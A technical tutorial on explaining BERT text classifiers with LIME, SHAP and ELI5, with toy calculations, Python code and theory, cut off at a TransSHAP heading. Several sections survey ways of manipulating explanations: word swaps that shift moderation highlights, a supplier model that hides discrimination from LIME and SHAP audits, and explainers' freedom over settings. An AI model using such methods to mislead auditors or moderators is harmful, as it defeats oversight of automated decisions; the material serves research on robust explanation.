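# Explaining transformer text classifiers with LIME, SHAP and ELI5, and testing whether the explanations can be manipulated

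## What a word-importance score is, and who could want to change it

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels from a fixed set to pieces of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "acceptable" or "abusive" to a forum post. Many of the classifiers in use descend from BERT, a neural network that Google researchers published in 2018. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why a particular review was marked negative. Feature-attribution libraries such as LIME, SHAP and ELI5 provide a partial explanation by scoring each word of a text for how much it moved the classifier's output on that text. Engineers use the scores to find faults in a model, and companies use them to justify its decisions to customers or regulators. The scores are estimates that depend on the text, the model and the library's settings. Someone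 who controls any of these may be able to change the scores without changing the classifier's decision.

Large language models have taken over much of language processing, but less of text classification. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The best BERT-type model scored higher on news topics (94.6 against 91.4 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weighs all labels equally) and slightly higher on encyclopedia categories. The two groups tied on short phrases from film reviews, and the large language models scored higher on full-length reviews, 96.5 to 94.8. On the full-length reviews, a million requests cost 12 to 33 dollars with the BERT family and 843 to 2,120 dollars with the large language models, at January 2026 prices. Newer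 large language models may well be more accurate. But most attribution methods need class probabilities, which a company can get from a classifier it runs itself but which commercial language-model services often withhold.

### From text to probability

A BERT-style classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer splits any word missing from the vocabulary into smaller pieces. In an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and "##ing", where the hash signs mark a continuation. Anyone who wants a single score for "scrolling" therefore has to decide how to combine the scores of its two tokens. The tokenizer also adds a classification token, which stands for no word, at the start of the text and a separator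 token at the end.

Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to when the input contains two. Twelve layers then recompute every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens to its left and right, so the final vector for "good" in "not very good" differs from the one in "very good".

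Only the final vector of the classification token, *C*, goes on to the output. The classifier multiplies it by a weight matrix with one row per label and adds a constant for each label, which gives one class score per label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z = WC + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the score for "negative" is 1.73 higher than the score for "positive", the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Engineers turn a pre-trained BERT into a classifier by adding *W* and *b* and training all the parameters on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning.

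Classifiers built on BERT's successors still use this recipe. *NeoMME* (2026) describes ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as updates of BERT's design with longer inputs and newer components, and *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) adds the same output layer to ModernBERT to sort opinions into five classes.

An attribution method can measure changes in the class scores or changes in the probabilities, and the two are not proportional. With two labels, moving a probability from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about as large a change in the class scores as moving it from 0.50 to 0.84. If the classifier is already nearly certain about a text, a word can therefore look negligible just because the explainer measured probabilities.

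### Scoring words by removing them

An attribution is a list of scores, one per word or token, that measure how much each one moved the classifier's output on a given text. Scores are positive for words that raised the output and negative for words that lowered it. The most direct way to get these scores is masking, which means deleting a word or replacing it with a neutral token and measuring how the output changes.

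An invented classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It handles the sentence "not very good" and returns these probabilities of "positive" for every subset of the three words:

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| very | 0.50 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not, very | 0.40 |
| not, good | 0.20 |
| very, good | 0.95 |
| not, very, good | 0.15 |

Leave-one-out, the simplest attribution method, takes the output for the full text and subtracts the output for the text without the word:

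- not: 0.15 − 0.95 = −0.80
- very: 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05
- good: 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25

So "not" had the largest effect, as one would hope. The negative score for "good" is odder, and arises because this classifier treats "not very" alone as only mildly negative. Adding "good" completes the negation and lowers the score. If we had instead added each word by itself to an empty text, "good" would have scored +0.40, "not" −0.10 and "very" zero. Both sets of scores describe the classifier correctly, but they use different rows of the table. LIME and SHAP differ from both largely in which rows they use and how they weight them.

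The empty text in that second calculation is a baseline input, the neutral input from which an attribution method measures change. Here it has a probability of 0.50, and the full sentence lies 0.35 below it. Many methods divide exactly this difference among the words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, write the requirement as

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

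where φᵢ is the score of word *i*, *x* the text and *x′* the baseline. Leave-one-out does not meet it, since its three scores add up to −1.10. The choice of baseline also settles what there is to explain: measured from "good" alone, at 0.90, the same sentence has a fall of 0.75 to account for. Zero vectors, averages over the data, real examples from the training set and paraphrases have all served as baselines, and Sarpong and Commey's view is that none of them is right in itself. A baseline is part of the question, and a report of the scores should state it.

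Removing a word from the input to a real BERT is not straightforward. Deleting it moves every later word to a new position, which changes those words' embeddings too. Replacing it with BERT's mask token keeps the positions, but as Devlin and colleagues point out, that token occurs in pre-training and not in fine-tuning, so the finished classifier may never have learned how to handle it. A third option is to set the word's embedding to zero. All three methods produce inputs unlike the classifier's training data, and Sarpong and Commey call the output on such inputs extrapolation. If the probability drops when a word is removed, the cause may be the word's importance or just the unusual input.

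### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how far an attribution reflects what the classifier actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The score of −0.25 for "good" would look like a mistake to many readers, but it measures exactly how the output changes when the word is removed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding explanation, and has no way of noticing that the explanation has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

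So people cannot test faithfulness by looking at the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but they would learn nothing about what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparison with human-provided labels as a test, because an explainer should be able to explain wrong predictions too.

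The remaining evidence is indirect. A common test deletes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the output changes as much as the scores imply. But the test relies on the same masking as many of the explainers, so it shares their problem with strange inputs. Leave-one-out always passes the single-word version, because its score is defined as the change in output when that word is removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and conclusions vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of text, rather than whether it is faithful, because an explanation is a summary that loses information and will always misrepresent the model on some inputs.

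### Changing the prediction or changing the explanation

Most research on fooling text classifiers tries to change the label. Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues (2023) reproduce a typical case in *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning*. A classifier rates "offers that rare combination of entertainment and education" as positive, but rates it as negative once "prescribes" replaces "offers" and "sparse" replaces "rare". They then run LIME on texts before and after such attacks. Any difference in the explanations is unsurprising, because a faithful explanation should change when the classifier's decision does.

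An attack on the explanation keeps the label and changes the scores. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, give the example "press the delete key", which a sentiment classifier labels negative. Replacing "press" with "hit" leaves the label negative, but the correlation between the old and new word scores is close to zero. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes the reverse attack, which changes the classifier's output and keeps the explanation close to the original, so the wrong label comes with a familiar-looking justification. Vadillo (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, adds that when someone checks the input, label and explanation together, which attack will work depends on that person's expertise and on what the explanation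 is for.

### Who controls the text, the model or the explainer

Three people are in a position to change an explanation, and they control different things.

A text's author controls its wording and may have reason to change its word-importance scores. Suppose that a platform's classifier flags a post as abusive and a human moderator sees the post with its highest-scoring words highlighted. If the author cannot avoid the flag but can shift the highlights to harmless words, the moderator may take the flag for an error and restore the post. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) studies an author who can replace words but not insert or delete them, and who can query the classifier for its class scores and explanations without seeing its parameters. This is more access than an author would usually have in content moderation, because platforms would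 seldom show the word scores. More realistically, the author would prepare the post on a similar model and hope that the effect carries over, which it partly did in the paper's experiments.

The supplier of the model controls its parameters. Suppose a bank buys a classifier for loan-application letters and runs LIME or SHAP itself to show its regulator that the classifier does not discriminate. The supplier cannot change the bank's letters or software, but it can exploit the strange inputs that masking creates. In the toy example, the supplier could make the model return 0.20 for every copy of the sentence that contains a mask token. The full sentence would still score 0.15, so the prediction would not change, but leave-one-out would give all three words −0.05 and no longer show the role of "not". Sarpong and Commey summarise a real attack of this type, by Slack and colleagues, in which a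 model discriminates on ordinary data but appears not to when LIME and SHAP are used to explain it. Those experiments used tables of data on crime and credit, not text. Altering a model is also more efficient than altering a text. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker usually looks for one set of parameters that corrupts the explanations of many inputs at once.

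The person who runs the explainer controls the settings. For example, an insurer's audit department might ask the team behind its claims classifier to show that claimants' names play no part in its decisions, and that team would produce the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) lists what such a provider can choose, which includes the explanation method, its parameters and, for some methods, the reference dataset. A provider who also trains the classifier can shape its decision boundary. The paper argues that these choices give the provider enough freedom to produce explanations nobody can contest, even without optimising against a particular method. The toy classifier is a small example of this freedom, since the team could report a score of −0.25 or +0.40 for "good" and defend either number. An auditor who reran the calculation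 with the same settings would get the same result, so this kind of manipulation is hard to catch unless the auditor tries other settings.

### Attribution robustness

For the author of the text there is a standard way to state how much damage is possible. Attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes when somebody slightly edits the text and the predicted label stays the same. Its formal definition looks for the worst case:

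$$\Delta(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} d\big(A(\tilde{s},F),\, A(s,F)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i F_i(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_i F_i(s)$$

Here *s* is the original text, *s̃* is an edited version, and *N(s)* is the set of texts that count as near *s*. *F* is the classifier, and *Fᵢ* is its probability for label *i*. *A* is the attribution method, and *d* measures the distance between two attributions, for instance based on their correlation. The condition on the right keeps the label fixed. A large Δ means the explanation is fragile. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay and colleagues report one minus this maximum, so higher values mean more robustness.

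The plain maximum doesn't distinguish a barely visible edit from a clumsy one if both count as near the original text. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues therefore divide the change in the attribution by the size of the change in the text, and take the maximum of that ratio. For example, an edit that changes the attribution by 0.6 at a text distance of 0.3 has a ratio of 2, while one that changes it by 0.5 at a distance of 0.05 has a ratio of 10. The maximum ratio selects the second, subtler edit, although the plain maximum would select the first.

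Nobody can compute either maximum exactly for a text of ordinary length, because the number of possible edits grows exponentially with the number of words. Researchers instead search a small part of the neighbourhood, usually by limiting the substitutes for each word and the share of words they may replace. The largest value they find is a lower bound on Δ. A successful attack therefore proves that the explanation is fragile, but an attack can fail simply because the search was weak.

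The condition on the label also allows the classifier's confidence to change. In one example from Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, the probability of the predicted class rises from 0.78 to 0.95, and this counts as an unchanged prediction. The definition relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that assumption fails and the classifier used different words to reach the same label, the changed attribution is the faithful one. A large Δ alone therefore does not show whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) similarly traces the fragility of explanations for images to the vulnerability of the underlying network.

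The same notation covers the other two adversaries. The supplier changes *F* while *s* and *A* stay fixed, and the condition becomes that the new model must predict about as well as the old one over a whole dataset. The person who runs the explainer changes *A* while *s* and *F* stay fixed, so the label cannot change.

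## Explaining a BERT classifier with LIME and ELI5

Leave-one-out compares a text only with versions that lack a single word. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, also uses versions that lack several words or all of them. It fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on these altered texts and reports the coefficients as word scores. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear model that imitates the classifier near one text. LIME uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it runs on BERT without access to BERT's layers. ELI5, a general library for debugging classifiers, has its own implementation of LIME.

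### The algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the library does with a text. With the default settings in LIME's documentation, the steps are:

1. LIME splits the text at spaces and punctuation and lists the *d* distinct words.
2. It draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, all equally likely, picks *s* of the distinct words at random and deletes every copy of them. It repeats this until it has 5,000 texts, counting the original.
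3. The classifier returns the probability of the label in question for each text.
4. LIME gives each text a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the words still present.
6. It reports the ten words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The linear fit in step 5 minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

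$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 \right\}$$

Here *yᵢ* is the classifier's probability for altered text *i*, and *zᵢⱼ* is 1 if word *j* remains in that text and 0 if it was removed. The coefficient *βⱼ* is word *j*'s score, and *β₀* is the surrogate's output for an empty text. The penalty, with λ = 1 by default, shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau omit it from their analysis because the sum of 5,000 squared errors outweighs it when a text has a few dozen distinct words.

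The weight *πᵢ* comes from a function called the kernel, which depends only on the share of distinct words that LIME has deleted:

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the cosine distance between the original text, written as a row of *d* ones, and the altered text, written as the same row with *sᵢ* of the ones replaced by zeros. The kernel width ν sets how fast the weight falls as this distance grows. The library's default is 25, which corresponds to ν = 0.25 in this formula because the code multiplies distances by 100. At that width, a text missing one word in twenty has a weight of 0.995, one missing half its words still has 0.50, and one missing three quarters has 0.14.

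### Three fits to "not very good"

The toy classifier from the previous section has eight possible inputs, so we can work out the fit by hand. If all eight count equally and there is no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not", the outputs with the word are 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15, which average 0.2875, and the outputs without it average 0.7125, so the coefficient is −0.425. The same calculation gives 0.00 for "very" and +0.10 for "good", with an intercept of 0.6625.

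The +0.10 for "good" is the average of four changes in the table. Adding "good" raises the output by 0.40 or 0.45 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.20 or 0.25 when "not" is present. A linear surrogate has one coefficient per word, so it cannot represent a word whose effect reverses after a negation. For the full sentence, the surrogate predicts 0.6625 − 0.425 + 0.10 = 0.34, but the classifier outputs 0.15.

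For a three-word text, the distance kernel gives weights of 1, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003 to texts with zero, one, two and three deleted words. Refitting the eight rows with these weights makes the score of "good" negative, because rows close to the full sentence, where "good" completes the negation, now count for more.

| Fit | not | very | good | Intercept | Prediction for the full text (true value 0.15) |
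|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight texts, equal weights | −0.425 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.6625 | 0.34 |
| Eight texts, LIME's kernel | −0.62 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| LIME's kernel and its random sampling | −0.46 | +0.13 | +0.08 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The last row shows what the library would return on average, ignoring the small penalty. Only one of LIME's 5,000 samples is the original sentence, and about a third are the empty text, which the kernel almost ignores. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on texts of one or two words, and this fit is the furthest from the sentence it is supposed to explain. The short text makes this an extreme case. In an ordinary review, texts missing one or two words are close to the original and can stand in for it.

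LIME returns two numbers that help to catch such cases. One is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, and the other is the surrogate's prediction for the original text. Both are worth checking, because in the last row of the table R² looks respectable at 0.82 while the prediction is off by 0.28.

### What theory says about the scores

The toy result raises the question of whether LIME gets even simple models right. Mardaoui and Garreau answer it for classifiers that work on TF-IDF vectors, which are lists of word counts that give rare words more weight. They find that as the number of samples grows, the scores settle around fixed values, and they derive a formula for those values. With a very wide kernel the formula reduces, up to a constant factor and small errors, to

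$$\beta_j \approx \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid w_j \in x\big] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid w_k \in x\big]$$

A word scores highly if the average output over altered texts containing it is well above the typical average for the other words. This is a sensible definition of importance, but because it averages over heavily altered texts, the score may differ from the word's effect in the original text.

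For simple models, LIME scores words as expected. If a model returns 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a score of 1 and all others get 0. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a small decision tree that returns 1 if a text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The three relevant words received high scores, with "food" scoring highest because it is at the top of the tree, and the rest scored close to zero. For a linear model, a word's score was about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value.

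They also prove that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME scores are the sum of theirs, apart from sampling noise. This makes it possible to calculate LIME's scores for a simple negation rule that returns 1 if a text contains "good" and does not contain "not", and 0 otherwise. The rule equals the indicator for "good" minus the indicator for both words together. For a long text that contains both words, and a wide kernel, the paper's formulas give "good" a score of about +0.5 and "not" about −0.5. But deleting "good" from this text does not change the output, which is zero either way. Taking more samples would not fix this, because the scores converge to these values.

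The guarantee that LIME's scores converge is also weak at the default width, ν = 0.25. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), which at this width is exp(160), or about 10⁶⁹. LIME uses 5,000 samples. Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments still agree well with their formulas, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores from any particular run have converged. Two runs with different random seeds will give somewhat different scores.

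Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. ELI5's documentation also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

None of these results covers BERT. The general formula depends on the model only through its average outputs over altered texts, so it should apply to any classifier with bounded output. The reassuring results for trees and linear models do not carry over to BERT, because those models, unlike BERT, ignore word order and can handle ungrammatical input.

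### Running LIME on BERT

LIME expects a function that takes a list of strings and returns an array of probabilities, with one row per string and one column per label. BERT models in Hugging Face's `transformers` library return class scores for tokenised input, so a short wrapper has to connect the two:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSequenceClassification
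from lime.lime_text import LimeTextExplainer

path = "path/to/fine-tuned-bert"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(path).eval()

def predict_proba(texts, batch_size=64):
    texts, rows = list(texts), []
    for i in range(0, len(texts), batch_size):
        batch = tokenizer(texts[i:i + batch_size], padding=True,
                          truncation=True, return_tensors="pt")
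        with torch.no_grad():
            rows.append(torch.softmax(model(**batch).logits, dim=-1))
    return torch.cat(rows).numpy()

text = "The plot is thin, but the acting is not bad at all."
label = int(predict_proba([text])[0].argmax())

explainer = LimeTextExplainer(bow=False, mask_string=tokenizer.mask_token,
                              random_state=0)
exp = explainer.explain_instance(text, predict_proba, labels=(label,),
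                                 num_features=10, num_samples=5000)
print(exp.as_list(label=label))
print(exp.score, exp.local_pred)
```

The wrapper has to split the input into batches because LIME sends it thousands of texts in one call, more than most graphics cards can hold. The code also specifies which label to explain, because LIME explains label 1 by default, even when the classifier predicts label 0.

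An explanation that uses 5,000 samples needs 5,000 forward passes through BERT. Explaining a test set of 1,000 reviews therefore takes five million passes, compared with 1,000 to classify it. Many of the samples for a short text are duplicates, because a text with 12 distinct words has only 4,096 possible subsets, so storing the classifier's results saves time. Using fewer samples saves more time but makes the scores noisier. Interpreto, another explanation library, uses 100 altered texts by default and fits the surrogate to class scores instead of probabilities, so its "LIME" scores are hard to compare with the original library's.

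### Deleted words and damaged text

The code sets `bow=False`, which is not LIME's default. With the default, `bow=True`, LIME treats a text as a bag of words and deletes all copies of a word together. The two uses of "good" in "a good cast, but not a good film" would therefore share one score, although the first is praise and the second is part of a criticism. With `bow=False`, each position gets its own score. According to LIME's documentation, users should choose this setting only if the classifier takes word order into account, as BERT does. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, uses `bow=False` by default.

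The `bow` setting also changes how LIME hides a word. With `bow=True`, LIME removes the word, and everything after it moves forward. With `bow=False`, LIME replaces the word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ". A classifier with a fixed word list would skip "UNKWORDZ", but BERT's tokenizer splits it into several meaningless tokens, which the classifier then processes for each hidden word. The code above therefore uses the model's own mask token. The ferret library for explaining transformers also masks tokens by default when it runs LIME.

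Deleting words from a long text can also add new words to the classifier's input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the wrapper cuts off the rest, so deleting earlier words makes room for some that were cut off. These added words may then change the output. Masking largely avoids this because the mask tokens take up the space of the removed words.

The altered texts look unnatural under every setting. The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer*, which deletes words in much the same way, shows a sample made from a message about kidney stones that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can" and continues as scattered words and punctuation. LIME's kernel does little to keep such texts out of the fit. For a long text at the default kernel width, about 80% of the total weight falls on samples missing more than a tenth of their words, and about 18% on samples missing more than half. Mask tokens are a partial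 remedy at best, because Devlin and colleagues selected only 15% of tokens for prediction when they pre-trained BERT, whereas half of LIME's samples hide more than half of the words.

The surrogate imitates whatever the classifier returns for these unfamiliar texts. If the classifier tends to label garbled text negative, for example, every word in a positive review will seem to support the positive label, because its presence makes the text less garbled. A quick check is to run the classifier on a fully masked text. A confident prediction means that the classifier has a bias toward one label on damaged text, and some of that bias will end up in the word scores. The size of the distortion depends on the model, and a good R² cannot rule it out, because R² measures how well the surrogate agrees with the classifier on the damaged texts.

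### What ELI5 can do with a transformer

ELI5 is best known for printing a model's weights. This works well for a linear classifier on word counts, where each word has one weight per label and these weights fully explain the model. ELI5 can also show which features matter most in tree-based models from scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. BERT has no comparable weights to print, since none of its parameters is the weight of a particular word. ELI5's PyPI page does not list Hugging Face's `transformers` among the supported frameworks. Recent versions can highlight the token probabilities that OpenAI's models return, but these measure how likely the model was to generate each token and do not explain a classifier's label.

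A BERT classifier therefore has to go through TextExplainer, ELI5's implementation of LIME, which accepts any function from strings to probabilities. XAIFooler, a word-swap attack that a later section describes, ran on this implementation. The wrapper from above works unchanged:

```python
from eli5.lime import TextExplainer

te = TextExplainer(random_state=0)
te.fit(text, predict_proba)
print(te.metrics_)
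te.show_prediction()
```

TextExplainer also uses 5,000 samples by default, so it takes as much compute as LIME, but it differs at almost every other step. In ELI5's source code, about 70% of the samples come from deleting individual occurrences of words and 30% from deleting every occurrence of a word at once. Each sample's weight is its cosine similarity to the original text, with no kernel applied. A text that has lost three quarters of its words gets a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.14 in LIME, so heavily altered texts have more influence on the scores.

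ELI5's surrogate is a logistic regression, which adds up word weights and a constant, then uses an S-shaped function to turn the sum into a probability. Its scores are therefore in log-odds, while LIME's are in probabilities. In the kidney-stone example, the words add up to +5.93 for the medical label and the constant is −0.10, giving a total of 5.83, or a probability of about 0.997. A score of 2 can't be a change in probability, which cannot exceed 1, so a comparison of the two libraries should use their word rankings rather than their scores.

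TextExplainer's surrogate model takes counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words as inputs. The pairs help it represent negation, since "not good" gets its own weight. But TextExplainer takes its list of pairs only from the original text. In "not very good", the pairs are "not very" and "very good", so when a sample drops "very", the new pair "not good" has no weight. The option `position_dependent=True` replaces the counts with one feature per position, which separates repeated words but, according to ELI5's documentation, may need more samples for a stable result. Users can also pass a sampler that inserts the mask token instead of deleting words.

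Both libraries are old, but ELI5 has had more recent releases. Its latest version on PyPI is 0.16.0. The changelog dates this version April 2024, probably a slip for 2025, since it dates the preceding version, 0.15.0, April 2025. Version 0.14.0, which added support for current versions of scikit-learn in March 2025, was ELI5's first release in almost three years. LIME's latest version on PyPI is 0.2.0.1, from June 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded the last change to LIME's code repository in July 2024, with 124 issues open. Mardaoui and Garreau checked their analysis against LIME's code from October 2020, so the analysis should still describe the version that people install.

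### Reading a poor fit, and a good one

TextExplainer sets aside 30% of its samples and tests the surrogate on them. It reports two scores. The weighted accuracy is the share of these texts on which surrogate and classifier choose the same label, with closer texts counting more. The mean KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are, and zero is a perfect match. ELI5's tutorial works through several cases, all on the kidney-stone message:

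| Classifier | Surrogate | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine on words | Default | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| Artificial rule: odd text length, or "medication" present | Default | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Same artificial rule | With text length added | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| Linear model on fragments of 4–5 characters | Default | 0.020 | 0.92 |
| Same character model | Deletes characters, 5,000 samples | 0.22 | 0.56 |
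| Same character model | Deletes characters, 50,000 samples | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Same character model | Changes at most 3 characters | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In the artificial rule example, TextExplainer correctly highlights "medication" but cannot represent text length, and the low scores indicate that the explanation is incomplete. Nobody should rely on that explanation until a better surrogate raises the scores. With BERT, a poor fit may be due to word order, negation or too few samples, among other causes, so position-dependent features and a larger sample are reasonable first things to try.

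The last row shows that a surrogate can have high accuracy and still be a poor match for the classifier. When the sampler changes only three characters, almost every altered text keeps its label, so a surrogate can reach near-perfect accuracy by always predicting that label. The KL divergence of 0.71 shows that the surrogate's probabilities are still far from the classifier's. Accuracy can be misleading in the same way when BERT is so confident that deleting words rarely changes its decision.

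A good score is harder to interpret, because it can miss a mismatch between the surrogate and the classifier. The character model responds to fragments of words, but the default surrogate is fitted to texts with whole words deleted. Its KL divergence is still almost the same as on the word-based classifier, because the altered texts never separate a word from its fragments. Deleting single characters would separate them, but even 50,000 samples gave only a moderate fit, and one explanation took longer than training the classifier.

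Even a surrogate of the right kind can be wrong about texts that differ only slightly from the original. The tutorial also fits a small decision tree to the support-vector machine, with good scores on both measures (0.038 and 0.98). According to the tree, removing "kidney" and "pain" lowers the probability of the medical label to about 0.65. When ELI5's developers removed only those two words from the message, the probability fell from 0.995 to 0.89. The tree's estimate is an average over texts that had usually lost many other words as well.

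Removing six of the highlighted words from the same message lowered the probability to 0.38, which is decent evidence that together those words mattered to the classifier. The test does not show how much each word contributed. It takes only one extra query, so it is worth running on any explanation that will influence a decision.

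## Explaining a BERT classifier with SHAP

LIME's surrogate missed the classifier's output for "not very good" by 0.28. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, avoids this error by requiring its scores to add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the full text and its output for the baseline input. It divides this difference using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a payoff among cooperating players. In a text classifier, the words are the players and the output is the payoff.

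### The Shapley value

Suppose we start with an empty text, put the words back one at a time and note how much each one changes the output. The changes depend on the order, because in the toy classifier "good" raises the output if it arrives before "not" and lowers it if it arrives afterwards. The Shapley value of a word is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

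*N* is the set of all *d* words, *S* is a subset that does not contain word *i*, and *v(S)* is the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the *d* words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. With three words, the fraction is 1/3 if *S* is empty or contains both other words, and 1/6 if *S* contains only one of them.

Three words have six orders, so we can write out the whole calculation for "not very good":

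| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| not, good, very | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| very, not, good | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| very, good, not | −0.80 | 0.00 | +0.45 |
| good, not, very | −0.70 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| good, very, not | −0.80 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.433** | **−0.008** | **+0.092** |

The three averages must sum to −0.35 because the changes in each row take the output from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.15 for the full text. This property is the "additive" in SHAP's name. It is useful for checking that the scores account for the whole change in output, but it is weak evidence that each score is right, since a method that gave −0.35 to "very" and zero to the other two words would also have it.

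Other properties rule out that method. A word that never changes the output gets a score of zero, and two words with interchangeable effects get the same score. As with LIME, if two models' outputs are added together, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two models. Shapley proved that only his formula has all of these properties.

"Good" has a Shapley value of +0.092 but a leave-one-out score of −0.25. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding "good" last, when "not" is already present. The Shapley value also counts the three orders in which "good" is added before "not". In those orders it raises the output by 0.40 or 0.45, which outweighs the losses in the other three. Deleting a word with a positive Shapley value can therefore raise the output, as deleting "good" does here.

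The negation rule from the previous section ("good" without "not") has the same problem. For a text with both words, "good" gets a Shapley value of +0.5 and "not" gets −0.5, much like their LIME scores.

### KernelSHAP

A text of 20 distinct words has 1,048,576 subsets, too many to run through BERT for a single explanation. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's paper, runs the classifier on a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. The weights are different:

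$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the regression has to match the model's output for both exactly. For the other six subsets of "not very good", the weight is always 1/3. Solving the regression by hand gives −0.433, −0.008 and +0.092, the same values as in the table of orders. LIME with equal weights came close, at −0.425, 0.00 and +0.10, but its surrogate did not have to match the model's output for the empty and the full text. Sarpong and Commey list the match between KernelSHAP and the exact Shapley value among the known equivalences between attribution methods. This match holds in expectation, so a run that samples only some of the subsets returns an estimate.

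KernelSHAP also weights altered texts differently from LIME. For a 20-word text, it gives a version missing 19 words the same weight as a version missing one, whereas LIME's default kernel gives them weights of 0.008 and 0.995 respectively. KernelSHAP therefore depends more on nearly empty inputs, so the problem of unnatural masked text, described in the previous section, is at least as serious here.

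### TransSHAP

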